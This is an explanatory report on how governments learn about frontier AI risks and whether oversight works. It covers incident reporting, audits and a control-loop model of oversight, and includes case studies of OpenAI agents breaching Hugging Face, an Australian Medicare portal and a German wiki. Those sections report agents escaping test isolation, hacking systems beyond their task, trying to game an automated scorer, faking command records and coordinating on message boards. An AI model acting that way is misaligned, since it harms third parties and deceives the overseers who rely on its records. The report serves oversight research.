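# How governments learn about AI risks and whether their oversight of developers works

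## What governments need to know and how the information reaches them

Several governments now oversee frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. California and the European Union do so by statute. Others test models themselves or rely on voluntary agreements with the companies. Under all of these arrangements, there is an information gap between developers and governments, because the developers hold most of the relevant information. A developer knows how it trained a model, what the model did in internal tests, how its own staff use it and what recently went wrong. Governments have to rely on what the developer publishes or must disclose by law, and on what officials can find out themselves.

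An oversight decision can be too lax or too strict. Suppose an authority allows the release of a model on condition that the developer blocks questions about dangerous pathogens. The condition is too lax if users can easily get round the block, and too strict if the block turns away vaccine researchers and stops nobody dangerous. The authority cannot tell these cases apart until someone informs it of the results. Feedback is information about the results of an oversight decision that reaches the body able to change that decision. If an engineer knows that users are getting round the block but tells only her manager, the authority has received no feedback.

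Governments can more easily notice that a rule is too lax than that it is too strict. A lax rule may lead to an accident, and newspapers sometimes report accidents. An overly strict rule does harm mostly by preventing things, such as the launch of a product, and the companies affected have a reason to exaggerate that harm.

Officials often have to decide before much evidence exists. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) call this the "evidence dilemma" in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a synthesis to which over 100 experts contributed. Acting early may entrench a rule that doesn't work, but waiting for conclusive data leaves the public exposed. Government Transformation's *AI Safety Report warns governments risk falling behind accelerating capabilities*, a trade-press summary, ties the danger of acting early to a lack of technical understanding, which suggests that better information would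 help whether an authority acts early or waits. A mistaken early rule also does less damage if the authority learns of the mistake within months and can amend the rule.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments have a built-in information deficit and sets out an early plan for narrowing it. The paper points to early drafts of the EU AI Act, which failed to address foundation models, the general-purpose models on which many AI products rest. Under the plan, developers would report three kinds of information: details of training and deployment, risks and harms, and the measures against them. Only governments would receive the first kind, to protect trade secrets. The other two would also go to independent experts and to other developers that contributed reports of their own.

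Much of the plan deals with what could go wrong. Developers might misreport, by accident or on purpose, or fear lawsuits or damage to their reputation. A duty to disclose test results might even deter some companies from testing rigorously, since they wouldn't have to disclose results they never obtained. The plan proposes legal safe harbours and partly anonymous reports to address these problems, backed by penalties for false reports. The last problem it covers is that recipients may lack the capacity to protect, analyse or act on the information.

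### The main routes

Developers' routine reports are the most regular source of information. They include safety frameworks, which describe how a company will manage severe risks, and system cards, which describe a particular model and its test results. Some laws also require periodic risk summaries. These documents can cover matters that no outsider can observe, especially internal deployment, which is a developer's own use of its models, including unreleased ones. But the developer chooses the tests, the wording and often the level of detail. Reporting requirements don't always narrow that choice. As Kolt and colleagues pointed out, President Biden's executive order on AI required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations without specifying precisely what the reports had to contain.

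*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) examined how much a careful reader can verify from such documents. It combined published frameworks, system cards and enacted laws into a description of a generic frontier developer, then checked whether each safety task had someone in charge, a means of acting and a source of feedback. It recorded about 50 points where the description was incomplete or inconsistent. The documents were fairly detailed on technical controls such as access restrictions and monitoring, but much less detailed on who governs those controls. The paper found no named person or office for incident reporting, or for the risk assessments and quarterly summaries that correspond to legal duties. It also found a named authority for widening a model's deployment but none for narrowing it.

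This was a composite company, and the real companies may well have responsible officers they have never named in public. The researchers also acknowledge that other analysts would draw the model somewhat differently. So the finding concerns what outsiders can verify, and is little evidence of how well any company is run. But officials who have only the public documents can't tell a missing control from an undisclosed one.

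Incident reports work differently because an event triggers them. An incident report notifies an authority that an AI system caused, or could have caused, harm. Which events must be reported depends largely on the legal definition of an incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions in force. The EU AI Act requires reports of a "serious incident", which mostly means harm that has already occurred, such as a death or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. California's term, "critical safety incident", also covers some events that precede harm. For example, it covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. A developer could therefore have to report an event in one jurisdiction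 but not in the other.

Most definitions leave out the near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Mature high-risk industries collect near misses systematically, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI. There is disagreement about whether the law should require one. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, argues against it in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). It says that broad duties produce so many reports that officials miss the serious ones, and that voluntary sharing suits minor events and early warnings better. It adds that companies will share less if sharing can trigger a legal duty to report. Dixon and Frase of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology want mandatory reports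 of all incidents, including near misses. One argument for a wide duty is that harms that look trivial individually can add up to severe harm.

The Forum's worry about overload is reasonable, particularly for an agency with only a handful of staff. But its alternative has a weakness, because the Forum's own sharing agreement has so far operated only among member companies, and it still only plans to explore sharing with governments. A near miss shared this way helps members improve their safeguards but gives the authority no feedback.

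A developer also has to notice an incident before it can report it. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which humans, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. That figure covers only detected incidents, so it doesn't measure how many went unnoticed. Some harms are visible only to the people they affect. Incidents can also happen before a product launches. The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, began in a developer's own evaluation.

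Government testing gives officials results that the developer did not produce. It requires evaluation capacity, meaning the staff, computing power, model access and legal authority to test models. Testing is often most useful before public release, when a bad result can still stop or delay the launch. Unless the law requires otherwise, the developer decides which version the testers see and for how long. Kolt and colleagues contrast this with aviation, where regulators may conduct sweeping inspections of new aircraft technology.

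Even with full access, a pre-deployment evaluation mainly shows what a model can do under test conditions. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, a digital-policy project's summary of the international report, lists the main difficulties, which include pre-deployment tests that don't always predict real-world behaviour and developers that often keep key information proprietary. Officials also learn little from testing a model about whether the company's staff follow their own procedures. To find out, an authority can send a request for information, a formal demand for documents or answers, but it has to know roughly what to ask for.

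Third-party auditors, outside bodies that check a developer's claims or practices and report on them, can examine a company more closely. With access to logs and staff, they can compare written procedures with daily practice. The value of an audit depends largely on who chooses the auditor, who pays, and who reads the report first. Kolt and colleagues suggested that regulators approve the auditors and use them to catch misreporting. Independent researchers usually lack access to logs and staff, but they can test released models, read the published documents closely, as Carlucci and colleagues did, or collect incidents from the press and the public, as the AI Incident Database does. This work can reveal events that a developer never reported, as long as they left some trace outside the company.

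Developers have the least control over information that comes from whistleblowers. An employee can disclose what the company would prefer to leave out, such as that managers set aside a warning or that a safeguard was never put into practice. Companies still have influence through contracts and their treatment of people who complain. An employee may also see only part of the company and misjudge it. An authority that waits for whistleblowers can't choose when it gets information or what the information covers, so whistleblowing works best as a check on the other routes.

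### Oversight as a control loop

Engineers have studied similar problems in aircraft, refineries and power stations for decades. Nancy Leveson, in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), treats safety as a problem of control. Accidents happen, on her account, when nobody adequately enforces the limits within which a system is safe, and this can occur even though every component works as designed. Her model carries the name STAMP, for Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes. Its basic unit is a loop. A controller acts on some process, observes the result, and acts again. Leveson takes from earlier control theory four conditions that any controller must meet, whether it is a thermostat or an organisation:

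1. It has a goal.
2. It can affect the state of the process.
3. It has a model of the process, including its present state and how that state can change.
4. It can find out what state the process is in.

An authority that oversees AI developers gets its goal from statute and its means from powers such as fines or conditions on release. Its model of what it oversees is what its officials believe about the companies and their systems, and they check those beliefs through the routes described above. Leveson writes that "no control system will perform better than its measuring channel". If officials' beliefs become inaccurate, they can follow their procedures correctly and still make the wrong decision. For example, a regulator that wrongly believes developers use their strongest models only in isolated test environments will write rules for those environments.

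The second condition matters as much as the fourth. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as monitoring combined with intervention, and warns that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control when it gives people responsibility without the ability to prevent harm. The paper is mainly about people who supervise a particular AI system, such as a radiologist checking its readings of scans. A public body that receives excellent reports but has no power to act on them is in much the same position.

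Feedback can be missing, late, or wrong, and wrong feedback is the hardest to notice. Leveson describes major accidents, including Three Mile Island, in which operators sent a command to a valve and a signal wrongly indicated that the valve had moved. The designers had wired the signal to show only that power had reached the valve. Similarly, a report that a developer has adopted a safeguard shows that someone gave the instruction, but not that the safeguard works.

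Government inspectors can make this mistake too. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) reviews the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Partly because they lacked resources, the Dutch authorities relied on the operators of hazardous plants to identify their own shortcomings. At annual inspections, officials checked that a company had the right documents and made a few spot checks on whether staff used them. They either did not notice or did not react when Shell departed from its own safety system. Most of the feedback from the inspections was about paperwork.

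### What happens between the layers

Real oversight has layered authority, with many loops stacked on top of one another. A legislature, an agency, an auditor and a company each oversee the level below and pass information to the level above. In Leveson's model, instructions flow down and measurements flow up. At each handover, someone can delay the information, shorten it or leave it out. For example, an engineer at a developer might find a strange entry in a log. Her team lead mentions it in a weekly summary, a safety manager asks the lawyers whether it meets the legal definition, the lawyers send a short notice to an agency, and the agency counts it in an annual report to legislators. The legislators see only a number, even though everyone in the chain may have acted in good faith.

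Shell already had a useful warning before the explosion at its Moerdijk site. The explosion followed an unforeseen reaction between a chemical and a catalyst whose composition had changed over the years, and the changed catalyst had already led to similar incidents at other Shell sites. Leveson could not tell from the accident report whether Moerdijk's hazard analysts never received this information or received it and thought it irrelevant. At the Texas City refinery, another of her cases, staff were discouraged from reporting safety problems to their superiors.

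Layers of oversight also cause delay. Standards can take years to write, and practice changes in the meantime. Authorities often respond by delegating some of their checking to another body, sometimes the company they are checking. US aviation officials, for example, let a manufacturer's own staff certify parts of an aircraft. Delegation makes sense because the people closest to the work learn of problems soonest. But Leveson adds that an authority that delegates needs clear criteria and up-to-date feedback on how the other body performs. Investigators partly attributed several aerospace accidents to a badly managed move away from close oversight.

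Information can also get lost between two bodies at the same level. Leveson retells the case of a steel plant where a signal between two departments broke and stayed broken because each department was waiting for the other to repair it. A similar problem could arise under a suggestion by Kolt and colleagues that cybersecurity agencies should receive cyber reports and biosecurity agencies biological ones. The reports would go to people who understand them, but an event that is partly a cyber incident and partly something else could end up with no agency in charge.

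Researchers have begun to apply Leveson's methods to AI. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies her hazard analysis to frontier systems and suggests that it can identify missing feedback, which monitoring would then supply. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) models governance as a hierarchy of controllers. However, *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) leaves open whether STAMP is useful for AI at all, and warns that the more detailed such a model becomes, the more easily people assume a system is safe because it passed the analysis.

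The analogy is also imperfect because a developer that reports on itself, unlike a pressure gauge, has a stake in what it reports. The loop is still a good way to locate where information goes missing. It is less useful for judging whether a source is candid, so an authority needs some independent check for that.

### Why a count of reports can mislead

An authority can easily count the incident reports it receives, but that count can be a poor guide to how many incidents occur. In an invented example, 100 incidents occur in the first year. Developers detect half of them and judge 40% of those reportable, and 75% of the resulting reports, or 15, reach an office able to act. In the second year the number of incidents doubles, but developers detect a smaller share and apply the definition of a reportable incident more narrowly, so the office could receive 15 reports again, or fewer.

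| Invented example | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that occur | 100 | 200 |
| Incidents that developers detect | 50 (50%) | 80 (40%) |
| Incidents that developers judge reportable | 20 (40%) | 20 (25%) |
| Reports that reach an office able to act | 15 (75%) | 15 (75%) |

The office receives 15 reports in both years and may conclude that its rules are working, although incidents have doubled. The number of reports equals the number of incidents multiplied by the share detected, the share of those judged reportable, and the share of those whose reports arrive, so the office can't work out the number of incidents from the report count alone. It could also make the opposite mistake. If incidents had stayed at 100 and developers had learned to detect all of them, with the other first-year rates unchanged, the office would have received 30 reports and might have concluded that danger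 was growing when only monitoring had improved.

In this example, developers judge 20 incidents reportable in both years, so asking them for that number would not reveal the increase. The number of incidents they detect, however, rises from 50 to 80. An authority that could inspect the events developers decided not to report would therefore learn more than one that only counted the reports it received, but it would still see a rise of 60% when the true rise was 100%. To estimate how many incidents nobody detected, it would need evidence from outside the developers' own monitoring, such as its own tests or complaints from users.

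Even a perfect count would not determine how the information is used. Sidhu and colleagues stress that collecting reports does not by itself produce learning. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, makes the related point that having a way to receive reports is not the same as having the capacity to act on them. The same four questions therefore apply to each case of AI oversight.

1. Did anyone produce the information? Someone has to detect an event, run a test or keep a log before there is anything to send.
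2. Did it reach the right body? The right body is one with the power to change the decision in question. A notice that stops with a trade association, or with an agency that has no jurisdiction, doesn't count.
3. Could that body check it? Checking takes expertise and access, and a source other than the company whose conduct is at issue.
4. Did a decision change? Before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, engineers had data on damaged seals from earlier flights and had voiced concern about cold weather, and the launch went ahead. An unchanged decision is not always a failure, since officials may weigh the new evidence and find that the old rule was sound. In that case they should be able to show what they looked at and why it left them where they were.

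## The Hugging Face breach of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, using a test called ExploitGym. In this test, an AI agent (a program that uses a model to work through a task in many steps) has to exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software. Agents that should have been isolated found flaws in a shared service inside the test environment, used it to reach the internet, and broke into part of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, its staff did not connect the attack with their test until a week after the attack ended.

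### Who knew what, and when

Accounts of the attack give different start dates because they start from different events. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August dates the agents' first access to the internet to 8 July. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a reconstruction by Hugging Face that begins on 9 July, with a stage in which the agents took over a server elsewhere and used it as a base. The agents began attacking Hugging Face's own production systems on 11 July, according to OpenAI's report. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, gives the same date in Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026). The intrusion into Hugging Face lasted until 13 July.

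| Date (2026) | Event | What the companies knew | What governments had heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–10 July | Agents reach the internet and collect Hugging Face login credentials that users had left exposed | Neither company had noticed | No report known |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which detects them and cuts off their access | Hugging Face knew of an intruder; OpenAI did not | Hugging Face told law enforcement at some point before 16 July |
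| 16 July | Hugging Face publishes a disclosure | Hugging Face knew that the intruder was an AI agent, but not whose | Law enforcement agencies had Hugging Face's report |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data | OpenAI knew of the attack, but not of its own part in it | No change known |
| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring flags odd activity on OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI knew that test agents were misbehaving, but saw no link | No change known |
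| 20 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face about stolen credentials, and the companies find that they are investigating the same attack | Both knew | No notice from OpenAI known |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its role | Both knew the outline and were still investigating | The announcement was public; by 23 July a White House adviser had received a briefing |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report, and outside investigators publish theirs | OpenAI had traced warnings back to May | Both reports were public |

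Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) shows that the company could tell the police little about its attacker. The company had recovered more than 17,000 recorded events but did not know which model was behind them. It suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had broken or an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run, and both guesses were wrong. The logs that could identify the model were at OpenAI, where nobody was looking for an attacker. Neither company could therefore have given a government a complete incident report before 20 July, even if it had wanted to.

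It is less clear what OpenAI told governments. According to Reuters, OpenAI noticed its agents' attack only after the FBI had heard about it. On 23 July, Combs (2026) asked in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* whether the company had informed federal authorities. The FBI declined to comment, and neither OpenAI nor the White House cyber office had replied. Rozen reported for Reuters that a White House official said the same day that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, had been briefed and was monitoring the situation. The official did not say who had briefed him. OpenAI's published incident summary mentions notices to Hugging Face and to the maker of the flawed software, but none to a government. That doesn't prove OpenAI sent none. It may not have been required to, since lawyers who examined the state laws on AI incidents doubted that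 the breach met the laws' definitions.

### The warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI had information it could have used to prevent the attack. On 26 May, agents in a training run reached the internet through the same shared service. Around that time, an internal team observed the disallowed access and saw an agent using an improvised message board where agents left notes for one another. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym run and to a message board of this kind, and advised that there was no need to stop the run.

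A week later the agents' traffic overloaded the service and caused an outage. On 5 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the service. The responders took it offline, blocked the routes they knew about and told the software's maker. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again the next day.

OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or what it meant. Some of their colleagues did know about it. People had therefore produced the information, but it had not reached anyone who both understood it and could stop the tests. If a government agency had asked OpenAI's incident leaders for a candid report on 7 July, it would have received an incomplete one.

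OpenAI also had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it did not run this software on these tests. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI made it after the event, when it knew what to look for. It is more certain that OpenAI monitored many of its training runs and most internal use of its coding agents, but did not monitor a test in which it had deliberately removed other safeguards.

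### What a short notice would have left out

Arnold and Llerena, the lawyers who doubted that state law applied, point out that existing laws require little more than a date and a brief summary even when they do apply. An invented notice of this kind might read as follows:

> Between 8 and 13 July 2026, agents running on two of our models, one of them unreleased, left a test environment and gained access to another company's systems. We have contained the incident and are working with that company.

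All of that would have been accurate. But *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) lists questions officials would still need to ask, including how the developer detected the breach, whether similar events had happened before, and what instructions and incentives the agents had.

The first public account, which OpenAI (2026) posted on 21 July, was fuller than such a notice. In it, the company disclosed that it had switched off some safeguards for the test, named one of the two models, and called the incident unprecedented. It also stated that its security team had discovered the activity internally. This was true of the alert on 19 July, but that alert concerned OpenAI's own systems and came six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. At a security conference in August, OpenAI said that it had learned of its role when it asked for stolen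 credentials to be cancelled and heard that they already had been. Willison (2026) highlights this detail in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. The July account omitted both this detail and the warnings of May and June, so a reader would have taken the breach for a first failure that the company had caught by itself.

OpenAI's original post also didn't mention other victims. A week later, Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reported that the agents had also hacked a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. Modal's chief technology officer confirmed the hack to Axios. OpenAI updated its post the same day to say that agents had used exposed credentials on four accounts at four services during the incident, and on a few more during other tests.

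The identity of the models mattered because Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was in Washington that week pressing officials for the release of a new model. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) described that model as the one that had just hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI contradicted this in its update, saying that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face and that the unreleased model was a research prototype.

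The August report added that on 19 July a different unreleased model had used material left over from the earlier attack to regain administrator access to the shared service. This model was from the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next release, but its final training was different. The July statement was still technically correct, because this second episode happened on OpenAI's own systems, but an official deciding whether Astra was safe to release would surely have wanted to know about it.

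Evidence from outside OpenAI was also incomplete. Hugging Face could reconstruct what the agents did from its own records and from agent logs it recovered during the attack, which gave the public a source other than OpenAI. It inferred from this evidence that the agents wanted to steal the test's answers. Relying on the same reconstruction, Fortune (2026) suggested on 29 July that the agents may not have considered their work cheating. Once people outside OpenAI could read the agents' written reasoning, it became clear that both interpretations needed correction.

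### The outside investigation

Three researchers did that reading, two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. The two organisations published the same report, so it counts as one investigation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. The researchers took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

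They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. About 95% of the attacking agents ran on the research prototype and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model. The agents' reasoning showed that most already had a way to produce the test's answers, but they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained those answers. They searched Hugging Face mainly for clues about that scorer. Many also wrote that the attack was outside their task or unethical but joined in anyway, while a few refused.

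The investigators relied mainly on a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' work, including their reasoning. On the first two visits they had around 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they criticised this selection as incomplete, OpenAI supplied almost 1,200, chosen by whether the agent had touched the message board. The investigators tested this larger set by drawing 100 messages at random and tracing each one to its author. They concluded that the set covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. They substantially revised and expanded their report as the data improved. The investigation was planned to last two days, and if it had ended then, it would have relied on OpenAI's first selection.

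The three researchers also had too much text to read in the time available, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, do most of the reading. They found that it made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, an agent had faked the record of a command it ran. All the fakes they found were small, obvious trials, but more convincing ones would have been harder to spot. An authority that demands a developer's logs after an incident of this type can't assume that they accurately record what the agents did.

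OpenAI set the scope of the inquiry and limited it to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first warnings in May and the second episode on 19 July. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. The investigators did not assess the safeguards, the full extent of the compromise, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned remedies. They could not establish how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They also did not verify OpenAI's technical report, which they had not seen before publication.

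OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published text. It limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty and cut some context on how the prototype was trained and used. The investigators say it removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They admit that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this influenced some judgement calls in the drafting, but they stand by their findings. A commenter on the LessWrong repost of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* objected to the terms and asked for the same level of access as official crash investigators. The investigators consider the exercise a strong precedent.

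Both views seem fair. The investigation produced facts that no notice to a government would have contained, and the report came out just over six weeks after the attack ended. But OpenAI decided that the investigation would happen and what it would leave out, which included most of what a regulator would need to judge the company's conduct.

### Why the test conditions matter

Much of the press described the agents as "rogue", and experts disagreed about the word. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, objected to it and to "loss of human control". In remarks quoted by Common Dreams, she argued that the developer had assigned the task and that people were mistaking a badly specified reward for autonomy. Timnit Gebru, who directs the Distributed AI Research Institute, complained in Combs's article that talk of rogue models distracted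 from what OpenAI had done. But Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, told WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* that the attack was "almost entirely self-directed".

The later reports contain evidence for both sides. OpenAI had asked the agents to hack, without the filters that its products use, and had trained the prototype to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. Some of the tasks were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. These facts fit Khlaaf's view that the behaviour was a predictable result of the set-up. However, the instructions limited agents to one specified flaw in the target software, and many agents acknowledged in their reasoning that attacking Hugging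 Face went beyond the task. "Faulty reward" may explain how the behaviour arose, but the agents were also ignoring limits that they could state correctly.

A regulator needs to know the test conditions to predict whether the same thing could happen elsewhere, even if it doesn't settle what to call the behaviour. If the behaviour depends on impossible tasks and missing safeguards, it makes sense to regulate how companies contain their tests, and a ban on releasing the model would be too strict. If the behaviour persists in ordinary use, the product itself may be unfit for release, and a rule about test environments would be too lax.

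OpenAI reported that, in a test it built after the incident, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software of the ChatGPT product. That suggests the conditions mattered a great deal. But the company did not publish the starting rate, and it has started tens of thousands of agents for a single set of tests. If, as a hypothetical, one agent in ten attacked infrastructure without the product's safeguards, a hundredfold reduction would leave one in a thousand, or 20 agents in a run of 20,000. Officials would need the underlying rates and a chance to repeat the test before they relied on the figure.

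### What officials did next

The first detailed accounts came from the two companies, journalists' sources and investigators OpenAI had invited. Outsiders had to ask for more information. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, told Fortune (2026) that he had asked OpenAI to release the agents' records with sensitive parts removed. Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, called in Fortune (2026) for more information about the incident and about how AI companies use their models internally. U.S. Representative Greg Casar demanded independent testing and mandatory disclosure of security incidents.

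Two federal inquiries could go further. Axios (September 2026) reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation of OpenAI over the incident. On 30 September, an official of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, confirmed a probe of OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, according to Reuters (September 2026) in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*. The FTC probe began before OpenAI's disclosure, Axios (September 2026) reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety*. Either inquiry could take up questions that OpenAI kept outside the invited investigation, such as who had heard about the message board by 27 June and why the tests continued.

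## Incidents that governments heard about late

Hugging Face caught its intruder within days. Several other incidents in 2026, including one in which the victim was a government, came to light weeks or months after they happened, because a developer searched its old records, outsiders found traces on the web, or a journalist asked a question.

### The Medicare portal

Services Australia, the agency that runs Australia's universal health insurance scheme, Medicare, also kept a website where researchers could look up aggregate statistics. On 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into this site and retrieved public and non-public files. It was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It had already tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. These details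 come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November.

The agent had found a way to run commands on the server through the public interface, without an account or password. It read parts of the program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

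Nobody noticed the breach at the time. OpenAI found it only because the Hugging Face attack prompted the company to search its records of earlier agent runs. Its security team had documented the case by 12 August, and the company told Services Australia on 10 September, 84 days after the breach. OpenAI was therefore unaware of the breach for up to 55 days, then knew about it for at least 29 days before telling the Australian government. A reporting deadline could have shortened only the second period.

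There were further delays inside the government. OpenAI had sent its email to an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public, and staff first saw it the next afternoon, during a daily check of the inbox. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, rated its impact as "low" and took the portal offline that evening. They also told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, that day. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard only on 19 September, nine days after the email. That afternoon, someone in the responsible minister's office had asked whether Services Australia had involved the institute. The agency's security chief replied that it had not, because it had concentrated on verifying and fixing the problem.

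That was a reasonable priority for a cybersecurity team. OpenAI's email described a "security vulnerability", and staff treated it as one, according to Information Age. But the email also disclosed that an AI developer's agent had broken into a government system without being told to. This mattered to officials who were not responsible for the website, such as those who might have to warn other agencies or decide whether Australia needed new rules.

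The delay also created a practical risk, though probably a small one. If OpenAI had written on 12 August and Services Australia had responded at the same pace, the portal would have gone offline about four weeks sooner. While it was online, anyone else who discovered the flaw could have used it.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September, Australian time. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that he criticised OpenAI's delay and said an investigation would also examine why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion. Officials still knew little about the rest of the agents' activity. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said contacts with the websites of three other public bodies, including the Institute of Health and Welfare, appeared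 "entirely normal". But the timeline published after the documents came out describes the agent's failed attempt to get non-public data from that institute. By early October, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites.

### OpenAI's explanation to parliament

OpenAI apologised on 28 September. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), it admitted that its models had accessed government websites without authorisation and that it should have handled its response better. Australia had asked Sam Altman to appear before a parliamentary inquiry into AI. He declined and sent Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, who gave evidence in Sydney on 6 October.

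Kwon said that OpenAI waited to contact the affected organisations because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* quotes him as saying the company had learned "that it is better to inform even with partial information". He also agreed that the breach might never have become known if OpenAI had not sent its email. The government depended here on OpenAI to search its own records and report what it found.

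OpenAI was reviewing about 50 petabytes of data with around 7,000 dedicated processors, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, and had notified over 100 organisations worldwide. Kwon told the hearing that the review went back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Few governments could repeat a review of that size even if they had the data. OpenAI used AI models to select material for its staff to examine, so its results depend on what those models flagged.

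Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the same hearing that the company had looked for unauthorised contact with Australian government systems and found none. The committee had no easy way to check this, since the government's monitoring had missed the OpenAI breach. Orr also said Anthropic would notify the authorities within days, or sooner, if it detected any such contact.

Australia and OpenAI did not yet have a reporting protocol on 15 October, when Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, told reporters that the two sides were still working on recommendations for one. OpenAI had promised a task force with independent Australian experts. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pledges Task Force After Hacking Of Australia Government Website* describes the task force as focused on notification and coordination with the government. Ministers were considering mandatory reporting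 of AI-related cyber incidents, and both OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry they would welcome it. By late November the government was planning AI safety legislation for 2027.

### The German wiki

OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach itself, but outsiders told the public about the company's agents on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Between 11 May and 2 July, thousands of agents used it to store results, exchange links and answers, and leave hints for later agents. Some also tried to get round their own restrictions and exploit security flaws in the site.

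Four researchers, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, reconstructed the activity. They counted 14,666 edits to 4,584 pages and attributed them to 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color, a Paraguayan newspaper. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports roughly 17,000 posts, so the total depends on what one counts. The researchers could do this because the wiki kept an edit history, which they used to rebuild pages that had since disappeared. The Medicare agent left no comparable record in public view, and outsiders would have had little chance of finding that breach.

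The researchers published on 4 September, and OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode. Reuters found that the company's leadership had known about the wiki weeks earlier, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. OpenAI explained, in a Reuters report carried by CNA, that the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. The company later sent the European Commission an incident report, but the Commission would not say when.

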